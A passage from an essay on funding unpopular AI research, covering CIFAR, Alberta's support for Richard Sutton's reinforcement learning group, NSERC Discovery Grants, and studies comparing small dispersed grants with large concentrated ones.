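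CIFAR's spending on its research programs fell from C$14.6 million in 2019 to C$11.4 million in 2020. Spending on the neural network program, the institute's most famous success, fell by about 40%, from C$1.25 million to C$743,000. The pandemic accounts for part of this, because it stopped travel to meetings. CIFAR was also starting four new programs that needed money. But the lost Ontario payment was larger than the whole fall in research spending, so it very likely contributed. CIFAR's spending fell when one of its own funders withdrew, so in this episode at least it was not counter-cyclical.

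CIFAR had little money of its own to fill a funding gap. It received its first endowment gift only in 2008, and between 2016 and 2021 investment returns supplied just 6% of its core income. Ottawa supplied 32%, private donors 27%, the provinces 24% and partner organizations 11%. A stock market crash would do little direct damage, though it might make donors less generous. Elections and government deficits are a bigger risk because governments supplied more than half of the core income. In 2017 CIFAR raised C$3.00 from other sources for each dollar of core funding from the federal department ISED, but by 2021 it raised only C$1.30.

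The federal government renewed its support in 2021, with C$48 million for the core programs and about C$160 million for the next phase of the strategy. On its website in 2026, CIFAR thanks the governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec, but not Ontario, where it is still based and which had supported it since 1982.

### AI safety in 2025 and 2026

CIFAR has begun to fund AI safety, which Hinton now considers urgent. He has noted that far fewer people are trying to prevent AI systems from getting out of control than are making them better. In November 2025 CIFAR launched research networks on synthetic evidence in the legal system and on linguistic inequality. In March 2026 it awarded more than C$1 million for "sociotechnical" challenges in AI safety, which concern how AI systems interact with people and institutions.

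That is about what the 2004 program cost each year, so it is not a trivial amount for CIFAR. The two networks' subjects are closer to the harms of existing systems than to the loss of control that worries Hinton, and they are easier to explain to a minister. A lawyer can already see why fake recordings in court are a problem, whereas the group that met Silverman in Vancouver wanted money to study something that most experts in its own field thought would not work.

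## Alberta's support for reinforcement learning, from iCORE to Amii

CIFAR left its researchers at their own universities and paid for them to meet. The province of Alberta, through two agencies, concentrated its money on the University of Alberta in Edmonton, which became a world center for reinforcement learning. The Informatics Circle of Research Excellence (iCORE), a government-owned nonprofit company, recruited leading computing researchers, and in 2003 it gave a research chair to Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. The Alberta Ingenuity Fund paid for a machine learning center that opened in 2002 and is now the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, or Amii. iCORE depended on a government ministry, while the Ingenuity Fund was financed mainly by an endowment, so Alberta's record can be used to compare the two kinds of funding in bad years.

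### An endowment built on oil

In 1980 Alberta set up a C$300 million endowment for medical research. Officials thought of a similar fund for science and engineering at the time, but nobody acted on the idea for twenty years. By early 2000 oil had reached $30 a barrel and the treasury had money to spare. According to *Alberta launches permanent endowment*, in the Canadian science policy newsletter Research Money, the deputy minister Roger Palmer liked that the government could invest a large sum once without committing to later spending. The province put in C$500 million and hoped to double it by 2005 if oil and gas revenue stayed high. Independent trustees ran the new foundation, called the Alberta Ingenuity Fund.

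The fund's main program was a set of research centers. In 2002, a council of twelve scientists, all from outside Alberta, chose the first two, on machine learning and carbohydrate chemistry, from ten full proposals. Each center was to receive C$1.2 million in its first year and about C$7 million over five years, according to Research Money's *Alberta begins long process of building province's future research strengths*. William Bridger, the fund's president, said that research quality was the only criterion and that the first round was "aimed at economic diversification 20 years from now".

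The contrarian part of Alberta's record is Sutton's chair, which iCORE funded. The machine learning center was not set up specifically to support reinforcement learning. Its four lead researchers planned to start with computer games and with biology, for example by predicting what proteins do. Machine learning in general was also not unpopular in 2002.

### Why Sutton moved to Edmonton

Sutton was born in the United States and became a Canadian citizen in 2015. Before moving to Alberta, he had spent most of his career in the research laboratories of telephone companies. iCORE's *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence* sets out the terms of his chair. iCORE paid C$600,000 a year for five years, and the university added about C$540,000 a year. The total budget was C$6.75 million, so about C$1 million must have come from elsewhere. The planned team had 18 members, including ten graduate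 students. At C$1.35 million a year, the group cost more than CIFAR's whole neural network program reportedly did.

Sutton later gave three reasons for the move, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Richard Sutton*: a tenured professorship, the quality of the people the university was hiring, and his dislike of American politics after the invasion of Iraq. Kennedy-Glans (2023), in *Edmonton AI guru Rich Sutton has lost his DeepMind*, adds that American funding for ideas like his had shrunk to very little. Alberta could hire at such a time partly because its budget depends on oil and gas prices, which have little to do with the popularity of AI.

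The appointment was risky because of Sutton's health as well as his subject. He had been diagnosed with melanoma in 1999, and the cancer had spread to his brain. It was in remission when he arrived, but the tumors came back. Doctors in Edmonton treated him with chemotherapy, and the tumors last appeared in 2004, according to the University of Alberta's *Unexpected insights from an AI rock star*.

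iCORE took much less of a risk on his ability. Sutton had written the original paper on temporal-difference learning, a central method of the field, and in 1998 he and Andrew Barto had published its standard textbook. The agency picked an established leader in an unfashionable specialty, much as CIFAR did with Geoffrey Hinton a year later.

### Learning from the next guess

Temporal-difference learning deals with the problem of late rewards. Suppose a backgammon program estimates its chance of winning from each position. It could wait until the end of the game and compare all its estimates with the result. Temporal-difference learning instead compares each estimate with the next one. If the estimate is 60% before a roll of the dice and 40% after it, the first figure was probably too high, and the program can lower it a little straight away. If *V*(*s*) is the estimated value of situation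 *s*, and the program receives a reward *r* on moving to the next situation *s*′, the rule is

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α [*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

The learning rate α sets how far each estimate moves, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, controls how much later rewards count. In backgammon the only reward comes at the end, so γ can be 1. With α at 0.1, an estimate of 0.6 moves toward 0.4 and becomes 0.6 + 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.6) = 0.58. Over many games, the effect of wins and losses spreads back from the final positions to the early moves that led to them.

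Few researchers expected much from reinforcement learning. Marc Bellemare, who moved from Montreal to Edmonton for a doctorate in 2007, recalls that people called it "the discipline that doesn't work". By then Sutton and his colleagues had a laboratory of about 30 people within the machine learning center, according to *What rose from the ashes of DeepMind Alberta* (Hemmadi, 2025).

The group tested its ideas mainly on games. The first game result on Amii's timeline of its work is from 2007, when Jonathan Schaeffer's team solved checkers. Amii describes this as progress on delayed rewards, but the solution came from an enormous search through possible positions rather than trial-and-error learning. Michael Bowling's team contributed more directly in 2013 with a benchmark built from old Atari video games, which let researchers test one learning program on dozens of tasks. Bowling's group also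 solved a two-player form of poker in 2015, and in 2017 its DeepStack program beat professionals at a harder form with no limit on bets.

### Graduates without jobs

The group's graduates were probably its most important product. Cameron Schuler, who ran the center from 2010 to 2018, says that by the end of the 2000s Edmonton was one of the most prolific places in the world for training AI students, but universities had few openings and Alberta's companies weren't very interested. Some graduates became ordinary software engineers in Silicon Valley. Brian Tanner left his doctorate unfinished and went home to Winnipeg to run a fire-safety company.

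Others joined DeepMind, then a little-known London startup. They included David Silver, whose doctorate Sutton had supervised, and Vlad Mnih, who had taken a master's degree in Alberta and then a doctorate with Hinton in Toronto. Mnih led the team that combined Toronto's neural networks with Alberta's reinforcement learning in a program that learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen. A neural network estimated the value of each joystick move, and a form of temporal-difference learning corrected the estimates. Silver led reinforcement learning at DeepMind when its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016.

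If Alberta wanted to build a local industry, its funding had poor results at first, because a British company got the benefit. But the funding worked very well as support for an unpopular field, because some people already knew how to do reinforcement learning when it became useful.

AI companies now use reinforcement learning to train large language models to reason through problems. In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery gave Sutton and Barto the 2024 Turing Award (Snyder, 2025, *Edmonton AI pioneer Richard Sutton wins Turing Award*). Alberta's politicians often mention the prize, but most of the work behind it was done before Sutton moved to the province. Alberta can more fairly claim credit for the laboratory and the students.

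Sutton still disagrees with most of the field. He told Snyder (2023), in *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google's DeepMind*, that large language models were "the flavour of the month, or maybe the flavour of the decade", and that he didn't see them as the best route to fundamental progress. He wants programs that never stop learning, and in 2022 he, Bowling and Patrick Pilarski published a twelve-step plan for building them.

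### The stock market slump of 2000 to 2003

The Ingenuity Fund started at the peak of the stock market, with about 60% of its money in shares. By March 2003 its endowment was worth C$420 million, according to Alberta Revenue's *Annual Report 2002-2003*. Payments to the foundation still rose, from C$1.6 million in 2001–02 to C$6.3 million in 2002–03, though the budget for the second year was C$10.7 million. They rose because the foundation was young and building up its programs, not as a deliberate response to the slump.

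The law made the shortage worse. It forbade any payment that would "impair the real value" of the endowment over the long term, without defining either "real value" or "long term". The provincial auditor said he could not tell whether the fund was obeying it. Bridger had to delay the second competition for research centers until the government explained how much he could commit, which held up new grants when other money was scarce. Since 2004–05, a precise rule has let the foundation withdraw up to 4.5% of the endowment's average value over the previous three years and save any unused allowance for later.

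By mid-2004 the market had recovered and the endowment was back to about C$520 million, but the province had not delivered the second C$500 million it had promised. "We're almost spent out," Bridger said in Research Money's *Alberta Ingenuity Fund off to strong start*. In 2005, with oil revenue rising, the government announced that it would double the fund after all, and Bridger's successor expected this to raise annual spending from about C$20 million to as much as C$50 million. By March 2009 the fund had received only C$200 million of the new money.

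### The financial crisis and the merger

The crash of 2008 was worse, and the endowment fell 23% in the year to March 2009, from C$838 million to C$645 million. The audited accounts in Alberta Advanced Education and Technology's *Advanced Education and Technology 2008-09 Annual Report* (2009) show that the foundation withdrew C$29.8 million that year, down from C$33.3 million the year before. The cap did not force this reduction, because the three-year average still reflected the boom and the year's limit rose to C$36.7 million. With its saved allowance, the foundation could have withdrawn about C$53 million.

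Spending on the research centers, including the one for machine learning, fell from C$10.7 million to C$9.35 million. The trustees had approved the lower amount in February 2008, before the worst of the crash, and the centers received all of it, so the crash does not explain the drop. The foundation's total grants rose by a quarter, to C$40.4 million, because it was also drawing, as if from a reserve, on money the ministry had given it earlier for water, brain disease and nanotechnology research.

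The Ingenuity Fund therefore kept its commitments to the centers through the first year of the crisis. It could have done more but chose to be cautious.

A government reorganization changed the funding system. At the start of 2010 Alberta replaced 11 research agencies with four companies called Alberta Innovates, one of which absorbed both iCORE and the Ingenuity Fund. Planning had begun before the crash. Bob Fessenden, a former deputy minister who had helped design the old system, said in Research Money's *Alberta set to unveil four new corporations* that thinking had gradually moved from pushing science forward to caring most about outcomes. The province's 2010 budget gave the four companies C$188 million, less than the old agencies had received, although an official said their base budgets were "generally not affected". In 2011 the head of the merged agency said in Research Money's *Alberta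 Innovates* that return on investment was one of the agency's main measures.

The machine learning center survived under a new name, and the agency continued to fund research chairs. But the province abolished the older medical foundation, and Global News' *Loss of medical research fund 'potentially catastrophic'* reported that the salaries and positions of some 250 researchers and physicians were at risk. The medical endowment still exists and is now worth more than C$2.7 billion, but the government can change by law what the money is for.

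### Oil prices, elections and Sutton's chair

Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and Alberta's planned surplus became a large deficit. In January 2015 the province canceled two endowments it had promised less than a year earlier, C$200 million for agriculture and C$1 billion for social innovation. Henderson (2015), in *Alberta axes new agriculture research endowment fund*, reports that the plan had relied partly on assets from the existing scholarship endowment, so even established funds were not entirely safe from new political priorities. In 2016 the government merged the four research companies into one, expecting to save about C$2 million a year.

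iCORE and its successors funded Sutton's chair at nearly the original rate through a financial crisis, two mergers and an oil crash. Alberta Innovates puts its support for the chair at C$8.8 million from 2003 to 2018, which averages C$600,000 a year for the first five years and about C$580,000 a year for the next ten. Inflation reduced the value of the annual funding by roughly a quarter over that period, and the totals could hide a bad year or two. The chair had no endowment, so an annual budget can provide patient funding if officials keep renewing it.

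The agency also reports more than C$35 million in funding for the machine learning center and Amii between 2002 and about 2021, or less than C$2 million a year. This modest support proved more reliable than larger promises when the provincial government changed in 2019. In March of that year the government pledged C$100 million over five years to attract AI companies. It then lost the election, and a spokesperson for the new government called the pledge an "unbudgeted promise", according to Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta budget a setback for diversification, says tech entrepreneur* (2019). Amii kept its C$2 million a year. That summer, however, Alberta Innovates froze six programs for small businesses, including projects it had already approved, while it waited for a budget (Agrba (2019), in *R&D organization Alberta Innovates halts funding programs for entrepreneurs*).

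The province increased its support for Amii during the pandemic in 2020, a very bad year, but the increase was meant to help industry. Amii (2020) announced C$9 million, of which C$5 million came from a program to reduce industrial emissions and was for helping energy and agriculture companies use machine learning.

### DeepMind's five and a half years

Google's DeepMind opened its first laboratory outside Britain in Edmonton in July 2017, under Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski. It offered good pay, a lot of computing power and experienced colleagues, and its staff didn't have to teach or apply for grants. Tanner came back from the fire-safety business to work there, and the laboratory grew from 10 to 27 people. Also in 2017, the machine learning center became Amii, an independent nonprofit and one of the three institutes in Canada's national AI strategy.

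In January 2023 Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced 12,000 job cuts, and DeepMind closed its Edmonton laboratory. One research scientist, Alex Kearney, defended her doctoral thesis on a Friday and lost her job the following Monday. DeepMind told the staff that it had chosen to close the laboratory because, unlike its other sites, it was not in an existing Google building. It offered them jobs elsewhere.

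The closure came during an AI boom, two months after ChatGPT's release. A company can drop a line of research even when its field is attracting heavy investment. Sutton says DeepMind never pressed him for commercial results, but he couldn't persuade its leaders to work on continual learning, and he expected the closure to shift the company further toward language models. Tanner had drafted a proposal to study how much language models might gain from reinforcement learning. The proposal was dropped when the laboratory closed, and other teams later showed that the gains were large.

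Sutton, who still had his professorship, said the closure of DeepMind's laboratory was "really worse for them than it is for us". Most of the others also did well, and almost all of them were still in Edmonton in 2025. Kearney and Tanner co-founded a company that makes AI tools for game developers, and it now employs about as many people as the laboratory did at its peak. Within days of the closure, Amii and the university announced C$30 million to hire 20 professors. By May 2026 they had hired 25, according to the University of Alberta's *U of A, Amii announce successful $30M recruitment campaign* (2026). Public money, which had built the group before DeepMind arrived, also gave some of its members somewhere to go after the closure.

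In November 2023 Sutton co-founded the Openmind Research Institute, an Edmonton nonprofit that supports young AI researchers who want to follow their own interests without pressure from universities or industry. He had told Kennedy-Glans that he wanted donors who cared more about the research than about making money from it, and that the results would be open and unpatented. Its purpose resembles iCORE's original one, but Openmind has to raise its own money, which makes it more vulnerable to a downturn than a provincial chair was.

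### What Amii and the endowment receive now

The science and engineering endowment is much larger than it was in 2009. Officials told the Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Standing Committee on the Alberta Heritage Savings Trust Fund* (2025) that the province's three research and scholarship endowments are together worth more than C$6.1 billion. Subtracting the other two leaves about C$1.6 billion for science and engineering. This endowment pays out about C$36 million a year on average, a little over 2% of its current value and roughly half of what the 4.5% cap would allow. Officials said its purpose was to support university laboratories and commercialization programs, whereas the plan in 2000 had been to fund mainly basic research.

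Amii's income has grown quickly. In July 2026 the province promised it C$50 million over five years, about as much as it had given in the previous 24 years combined (Swensrude, 2026, *Province's $50M for Amii to spur commercialization, adoption*). That is C$10 million a year, five times the 2019 level. Amii will also receive money from the C$2.3 billion federal AI strategy of June 2026, which pays for about 70 more research chairs across the country. In 2025–26 it received a federal contribution for workforce training.

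The provincial money has many purposes. *Alberta Supports Province-Wide Adoption of 'Defining' AI Technology with $50M Investment* (Thomas, 2026) lists contributions from five ministries: C$15 million each from technology and advanced education, C$10 million from social services, and C$5 million each from health and schools. Amii's *Putting Alberta's AI Advantage to Work* (2026) lists research as one aim, alongside AI training for the public, help for startups and wider use of AI in business. A social services ministry will probably want tools for its caseworkers sooner than a theory of continual learning. The five-year funding period also extends beyond the next provincial election, and Alberta's earlier large AI pledge did not survive the 2019 election.

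## Many small grants or a few large bets

iCORE's C$600,000 a year for Richard Sutton's chair was a concentrated bet on one person. Over the same years, the Canadian government was giving much smaller grants to thousands of professors in science and engineering.

A funder that wants to sustain minority research agendas can give many researchers a little money each and let them choose their own questions, assuming that some will choose unpopular ones. This works even if nobody at the funder can tell which unpopular ideas are good. Alternatively, the funder can pick a few unpopular agendas and give each enough money for a team and equipment, but this depends on somebody being able to tell which ideas are good.

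### Canada's Discovery Grants

The Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) has a large, long-running base funding program called Discovery Grants. A grant usually lasts five years and supports a researcher's whole research program, with no fixed list of deliverables. The university pays the professor's salary, and the grant pays for students, supplies and fieldwork. Reviewers judge the applicant's past research and record of training students as well as the proposal, so the decision depends largely on the applicant.

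In 2025, 2,125 of 3,375 applicants (63%) won an NSERC grant, according to provisional results (NSERC, 2025). The average grant was C$46,967 a year. The success rate was 62% in 2012, compared with 23% in 2010 at the American NSF, which awards much larger grants (Fortin and Currie, 2013, *Big Science vs. Little Science*).

| Applicants in 2025 | Success rate | Average grant per year |
|---|---|---|
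| Early-career researchers | 57% | C$38,110 |
| Established researchers, first renewal | 69% | C$48,649 |
| Established researchers, later renewals | 81% | C$51,559 |
| Established researchers without a current grant | 38% | C$44,809 |

Professors who have already renewed a grant once have about a four-in-five chance of renewing it again, while established professors without a grant have less than a two-in-five chance of getting one. Some of that gap reflects the quality of the applicants, but it also suggests the program is better at keeping people in an unpopular subject than at letting them back in after they lose their funding.

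The 2026 competition gave C$546.4 million to 2,312 researchers, according to NSERC's *Minister Joly announces over $630 million federal investment in Canadian research*. UBC (2026), the University of British Columbia's list of its winners, gives the length of the awards as five years, so the average is again about C$47,000 a year. Because a new group starts every year, roughly 11,000 researchers hold a grant at any time.

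Geoffrey Hinton is the program's most famous beneficiary. NSERC says it supported his research from 1986 to 2017, though perhaps not continuously, since he spent three of those years in London. At a press conference after he won the Nobel Prize, Hinton said that Canada has less research money than the United States but "uses its money quite wisely", and he credited NSERC's support for curiosity-driven research (University of Toronto, *In his words*, 2024). NSERC's president has told a parliamentary committee about Hinton's thanks and said "We give fairly small grants", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Kirsty Duncan, then the federal science minister, also used Hinton as her standard example when arguing for basic research (University of Toronto, *'It all starts with discovery research,' federal science minister says*).

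One Nobel Prize can't show that the policy works well, because the thousands of Discovery Grants that led to nothing remarkable get less attention. Hinton was also better supported than most. His main Canadian grant paid C$82,500 a year in 1998, and CIFAR's fellowship later came on top of his federal money. But his case shows how base funding can protect an unpopular idea. NSERC's reviewers only had to think that Hinton was a good scientist, whether or not they believed that neural networks would come to dominate AI.

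The protection is incomplete because a researcher normally needs a university post to hold a Discovery Grant. If departments stop hiring people who work on an unpopular subject, the grants will support fewer of them each year, even if no one at NSERC decides to abandon the subject. The program did not reach Alberta's reinforcement learning graduates who could not find university jobs, however good their ideas were.

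NSERC has also spread its money less widely. Parhizkari and Ghiasi (2026), in *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects*, found that its total funding rose between 2001 and 2024 while the number of projects it supported fell, especially after 2017. Between the early and later years, medical sciences and energy technology gained, while theoretical physics and chemistry lost ground overall even though money for partnerships with industry and other outside organizations rose. These totals combine Discovery Grants with partnership and training awards, so they don't show that Discovery Grants have become harder to win, and the similar success rates of 2012 and 2025 suggest that they have not. NSERC's funding still depends on federal budgets. Its spending on discovery research reached a record C$660.3 million after an increase in the 2024 budget, according to NSERC's *Powering Canada's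 innovation engine*, and the 2026 figure was C$630 million.

### Ten agendas or two

A small example shows what the choice between the two policies depends on. Suppose a funder can support ten unpopular agendas at a modest level, and each has a 5% chance of a breakthrough. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40%. If the funder spends the same money on only two agendas, each gets five times as much. Suppose this raises the chance for each to 12%. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.88² ≈ 0.23, or 23%. Spreading the money is better here, because five times the money buys only 2.4 times the chance.

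The order reverses if the modest grants are too small to do the work. If spreading the money leaves each of the ten agendas with only a 2% chance, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%. The two policies are equally good when each of the ten has a chance of about 2.5%, roughly a fifth of 12%. Spreading the money is therefore better if an agenda given a fifth as much money keeps clearly more than a fifth of its chance of success.

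The example also assumes that the agendas are independent, and they may not be. In the 1990s, slow computers held back many kinds of neural network. Suppose a shared obstacle has a 50% chance of defeating every agenda, and that without it the chance of success doubles, to 10% for each of the ten agendas and 24% for each of the two. Each agenda's overall chance of success is unchanged, but the chance of at least one success is now 33% for the ten and 21% for the two. Spreading money over ten agendas therefore helps less when they are versions of the same idea.

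### What larger grants buy

Fortin and Currie measured how much extra output a larger grant buys in ordinary science. They took 374 researchers who won Discovery Grants in 2002 in animal biology, chemistry, or ecology and evolution, and added up each one's funding over four years. They then counted the papers each researcher published from 2003 to 2006, the citations to those papers by 2012, the citations to the most cited one, and the number that ranked among roughly the top 5% in the field. They assumed that impact *I* depends on funding *F* as

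*I* = *aF*ᵇ

where *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the data. If *b* is 1, doubling the grant doubles the impact. If *b* is less than 1, large grants achieve less per dollar, and if it is more than 1, they achieve more. In the portfolio example, a rise from 5% to 12% for five times the money corresponds to a *b* of about 0.54, and a rise from 2% to 12% to about 1.1.

Most of the estimates were below 1. They ranged from 0.22 to 0.43 for the number of highly cited papers, and from 0.57 to 0.79 for citations to the best paper. A few in chemistry were slightly above 1, but too close to rule out a true value of 1. Funding explained between 3% and 28% of the differences between researchers.

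Because researchers with similar grants had such different results, funding more people gave better odds of a highly cited paper. A researcher with twice the average grant could expect a best paper with 58% more citations than the best paper of someone with an average grant. But two average grants cost a funder the same, and the better-funded researcher's best paper had 14% fewer citations, on average, than the best paper from two researchers with average grants. Two smaller grants also produced 20% more highly cited papers than one grant of twice the size. Researchers whose funding increased did not publish more afterwards.

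This is fairly strong evidence against large grants for ordinary university research in three fields. It is weaker evidence about unpopular work, because citations over ten years mostly measure what other researchers already want to read. LSTM appeared in 1997 and did not win a contest until 2009, so a study with the same ten-year window would have missed most of its influence. Everyone in the sample also had a grant, so the results don't show what happens to a researcher who loses one. Fortin and Currie also noticed that below roughly C$16,000 to C$25,000 a year, more money made no visible difference to output, though they had too little data to be sure. If that pattern is real, grants can be too small to be useful, as in the version of the example with 2% chances.

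*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers, 19 of which compared grant size with results. In 17 of the 19, larger grants brought worse results, no clear improvement, or gains that shrank above a certain size. The other two found that more money brought more output, but did not check whether the gains eventually shrank. The size at which gains shrank varied widely. At one of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), grants above about $250,000 to $300,000 brought only modest improvements, while at another the threshold was around $4.5 million.

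The 17 studies include Fortin and Currie's own paper, so they are not all independent checks on it. Another of the 17, *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016), is also Canadian. Nearly half of the 92 papers deal with medical research, and 28 are opinion pieces, editorials or similar short articles. Aagaard and colleagues suggest that the studies may understate the benefits of spreading money, because citation counts are biased against novel work. This is plausible, but the same bias could hide the benefits of a large, well-chosen bet on an unpopular idea.

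One study in the review, by Fedderke and Goldschmidt, examined funding similar to Sutton's chair. They compared 76 holders of South African research chairs with researchers of similar standing and found moderate gains in papers and citations. Among the strongest researchers, however, each extra paper from a chair holder cost 22 times as much. Sutton's chair might look equally expensive on this measure, but a count of papers would leave out the students his group trained.

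Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, tried to measure new ideas more directly. They studied 182,810 Japanese grants in the life sciences and medicine that began between 1991 and 2013. Professional indexers attach standard keywords to medical papers, and Ohniwa and colleagues called a keyword "emerging" in a given year if its use was growing faster than that of 95% of the others. They counted how often these keywords appeared in each researcher's papers in the six years after a grant began, with extra credit for the roughly one in a hundred whose use grew at least tenfold within ten years.

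Researchers with larger grants produced more emerging keywords, but grants of less than 5 million yen a year, very roughly US$45,000, produced the most per yen. Programs that gave small amounts to a wide range of researchers without outstanding records also did better per yen than more selective ones. As in Canada, the grants did not cover the lead researchers' salaries, the largest expense, which partly explains why small grants look efficient.

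The measure suits a patient funder better than a citation count does, but it rewards researchers for being slightly ahead of a trend. A keyword counts only if its use is about to grow, so a biologist who joined a rising field early would score well, while a researcher who spent the same years on an idea that took off two decades later would score nothing for it. None of these studies tracks an unpopular agenda long enough to show whether small grants kept it alive.

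### Longer grants and tolerance for failure

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering specific genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third project anyway. It succeeded, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended if he had not got good results in time.

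*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009 working paper, published in a journal in 2011) opens with this story and then tests whether a more forgiving funder produces more discoveries of this kind. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American organization, appoints scientists for about five years at a time and usually renews them at least once. It funds people, who are free to drop a project that isn't working. Those whose appointments end get two more years of support while they look for other money. Ordinary NIH grants last three to five years, pay for a defined project and usually go to applicants who already have preliminary results.

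Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, who mostly went on to rely on the NIH. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI group and dropped people with no close match, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners.

An appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) is estimated to have raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number in the most cited 1%. HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Their work moved further from their earlier topics and used newer keywords. Their results pulled ahead of the comparison group's only four or five years after appointment, by which time many ordinary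 grants would have run out. The first review was lenient. HHMI ended about 15% of appointments at that point and 28% at the second review, and recent achievements clearly affected the decision only at the second.

HHMI scientists also get larger budgets, so the study can't fully separate the effect of money from the effect of time and freedom. Per dollar, they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. HHMI may also have chosen people who were already about to try something new. Azoulay and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole result, partly because universities nominate the candidates, but they cannot rule it out.

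The HHMI study is good evidence for long, forgiving grants to scientists with excellent records. However, HHMI appointed people who had already published widely cited work in active fields, so the study leaves open whether the same terms would help someone whose whole field is out of favor. Discovery Grants offer similar freedom for a similar length of time with a small fraction of the money, but nobody has done a similar study comparing the two programs.

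European results suggest that career stage matters too. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarizes a study of the European Research Council by Veugelers and colleagues. Early-career researchers who won the council's grants were more likely to take risks afterwards than unsuccessful applicants, but senior grant winners were not. If this holds elsewhere, a funder that wants people to explore unpopular ideas should probably not reserve its least restricted grants for senior researchers.

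### The case for concentration

Some research costs are hard to divide. A laboratory can't buy half an instrument, and a subject that needs engineers, experimenters and theorists may produce little until all of them are working together. Large grants also let a leader recruit from abroad and plan several years ahead. Aagaard and colleagues found these "critical mass" arguments throughout the literature, but also several studies suggesting that the most productive groups are fairly small, with about five to eight people. That is more people than a single Discovery Grant can support, but far fewer than the 18 planned for Sutton's group.

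Concentration also reduces paperwork. In 2025, NSERC thanked more than 7,300 outside reviewers for helping to judge about 7,100 applications for all its research grants and scholarships. Fortin and Currie mention that funders could instead give every qualified researcher a basic grant without a competition. They cite Gordon and Poulin, who calculated that this would cost less than NSERC's reviews, though other researchers dispute the calculation.

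The strongest argument today for making a few large bets in AI is the cost of computing. In 2025 NSERC's separate equipment competition funded only 27% of applicants, dividing C$25 million among 191 recipients. That is about C$131,000 each, which buys little modern AI hardware. A professor with C$47,000 a year can pay a student or two to think about a new training method, but cannot train a large model to see whether it still works at scale. Two well-funded groups might learn more about which methods work at scale than ten poor ones, as in the version of the example where spreading the money cuts each agenda's chance to 2%.

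Inexpensive theoretical work was enough at some points in the history of neural networks, as when Hochreiter worked out in a student thesis why recurrent networks failed to retain earlier inputs. At other points, as in 2012, success depended on large datasets and fast graphics chips. A funder may not know which situation it is in.

A funder can sometimes avoid the choice by paying for people and equipment separately. In 2024 Hinton argued that governments should force large companies to give AI safety researchers the computing facilities they need. Small grants would then go much further, because they would no longer have to cover computing, the most expensive part of the work. But whoever runs the shared computers decides who gets time on them.

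### Selectors with the same blind spots

Concentrating money also means that fewer people decide which ideas to fund, and they may all make the same mistake. Extra funders don't help much if they judge ideas alike, as Rosenblatt found when ONR, ARPA and the NSF all declined to pay for large perceptrons. A country's research money can also become concentrated without anyone deciding that it should. Madsen and Aagaard (2020), in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, found that Danish funding went disproportionately to a small elite of researchers and a narrow set of topics. They suggest that this happened partly because funders had overlapping priorities, used similar standards of excellence and did not coordinate.

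Expert panels seem to mark down unusual work. *The geography of novel and atypical research* reports that the European Research Council's selection process penalized high-risk research, and that scientists with novel records received lower ratings in a Swiss program. But Swiss panels funded LSTM, so some unusual proposals do get through.

Panels are also inconsistent. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian analysis by Graves and colleagues, which estimated that 59% of the 620 winning proposals in a grant competition would sometimes have lost with different reviewers. Inconsistency can help unpopular research if applicants get several independent chances, but a researcher who depends on a single large grant has only one.

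Some funders have tried a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used one since 2017, and the NSF has proposed trials in its 2027 budget request. The idea is that one enthusiastic reviewer may see merit that is lost when a panel averages its scores. Advocates have in mind choices like Silverman's support for Hinton's CIFAR program, though he was an official, not a panel reviewer.

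Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. The conference publishes its reviewers' scores, so Wang could identify rejected papers with one unusually keen supporter. Wang compared their later citations with those of other papers the conference might have accepted instead. With extra places equal to 10% of the papers accepted each year, choosing papers with one strong supporter did about as well as a lottery. Choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores did better, by about 8 percentile points in later citations.

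This is a reason not to assume that a single dissenting expert must be right, but it does not rule out golden tickets for contrarian funding. The papers had few years to collect citations, and later records could be traced for only about 70% of them. Reviewers also risk nothing by giving a high score, but a reviewer with only one ticket has a reason to save it for a proposal that matters. The conference reviewers were judging finished papers in a fashionable subject, whereas grant reviewers judge plans.

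Some evidence favors letting individuals choose projects. Program directors at ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, don't have to follow a panel when they pick projects. According to a study by Goldstein and Kearney that Wang discusses, the directors tended to choose proposals on which reviewers disagreed, and the projects did no worse in the short term. ONR's program officers had similar freedom, and used it to back Rosenblatt in 1957 and to refuse him larger machines a few years later.

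Another option is to award grants by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council does this in one of its programs, after reviewers screen out weak applications. Applicants favor the lottery by about two to one. Drawing lots keeps prejudice against neural networks out of the final choice, though it can still affect the screening. It also gives exceptional researchers no better odds than anyone else who passes the screening, so it suits small grants better than a 15-year chair.

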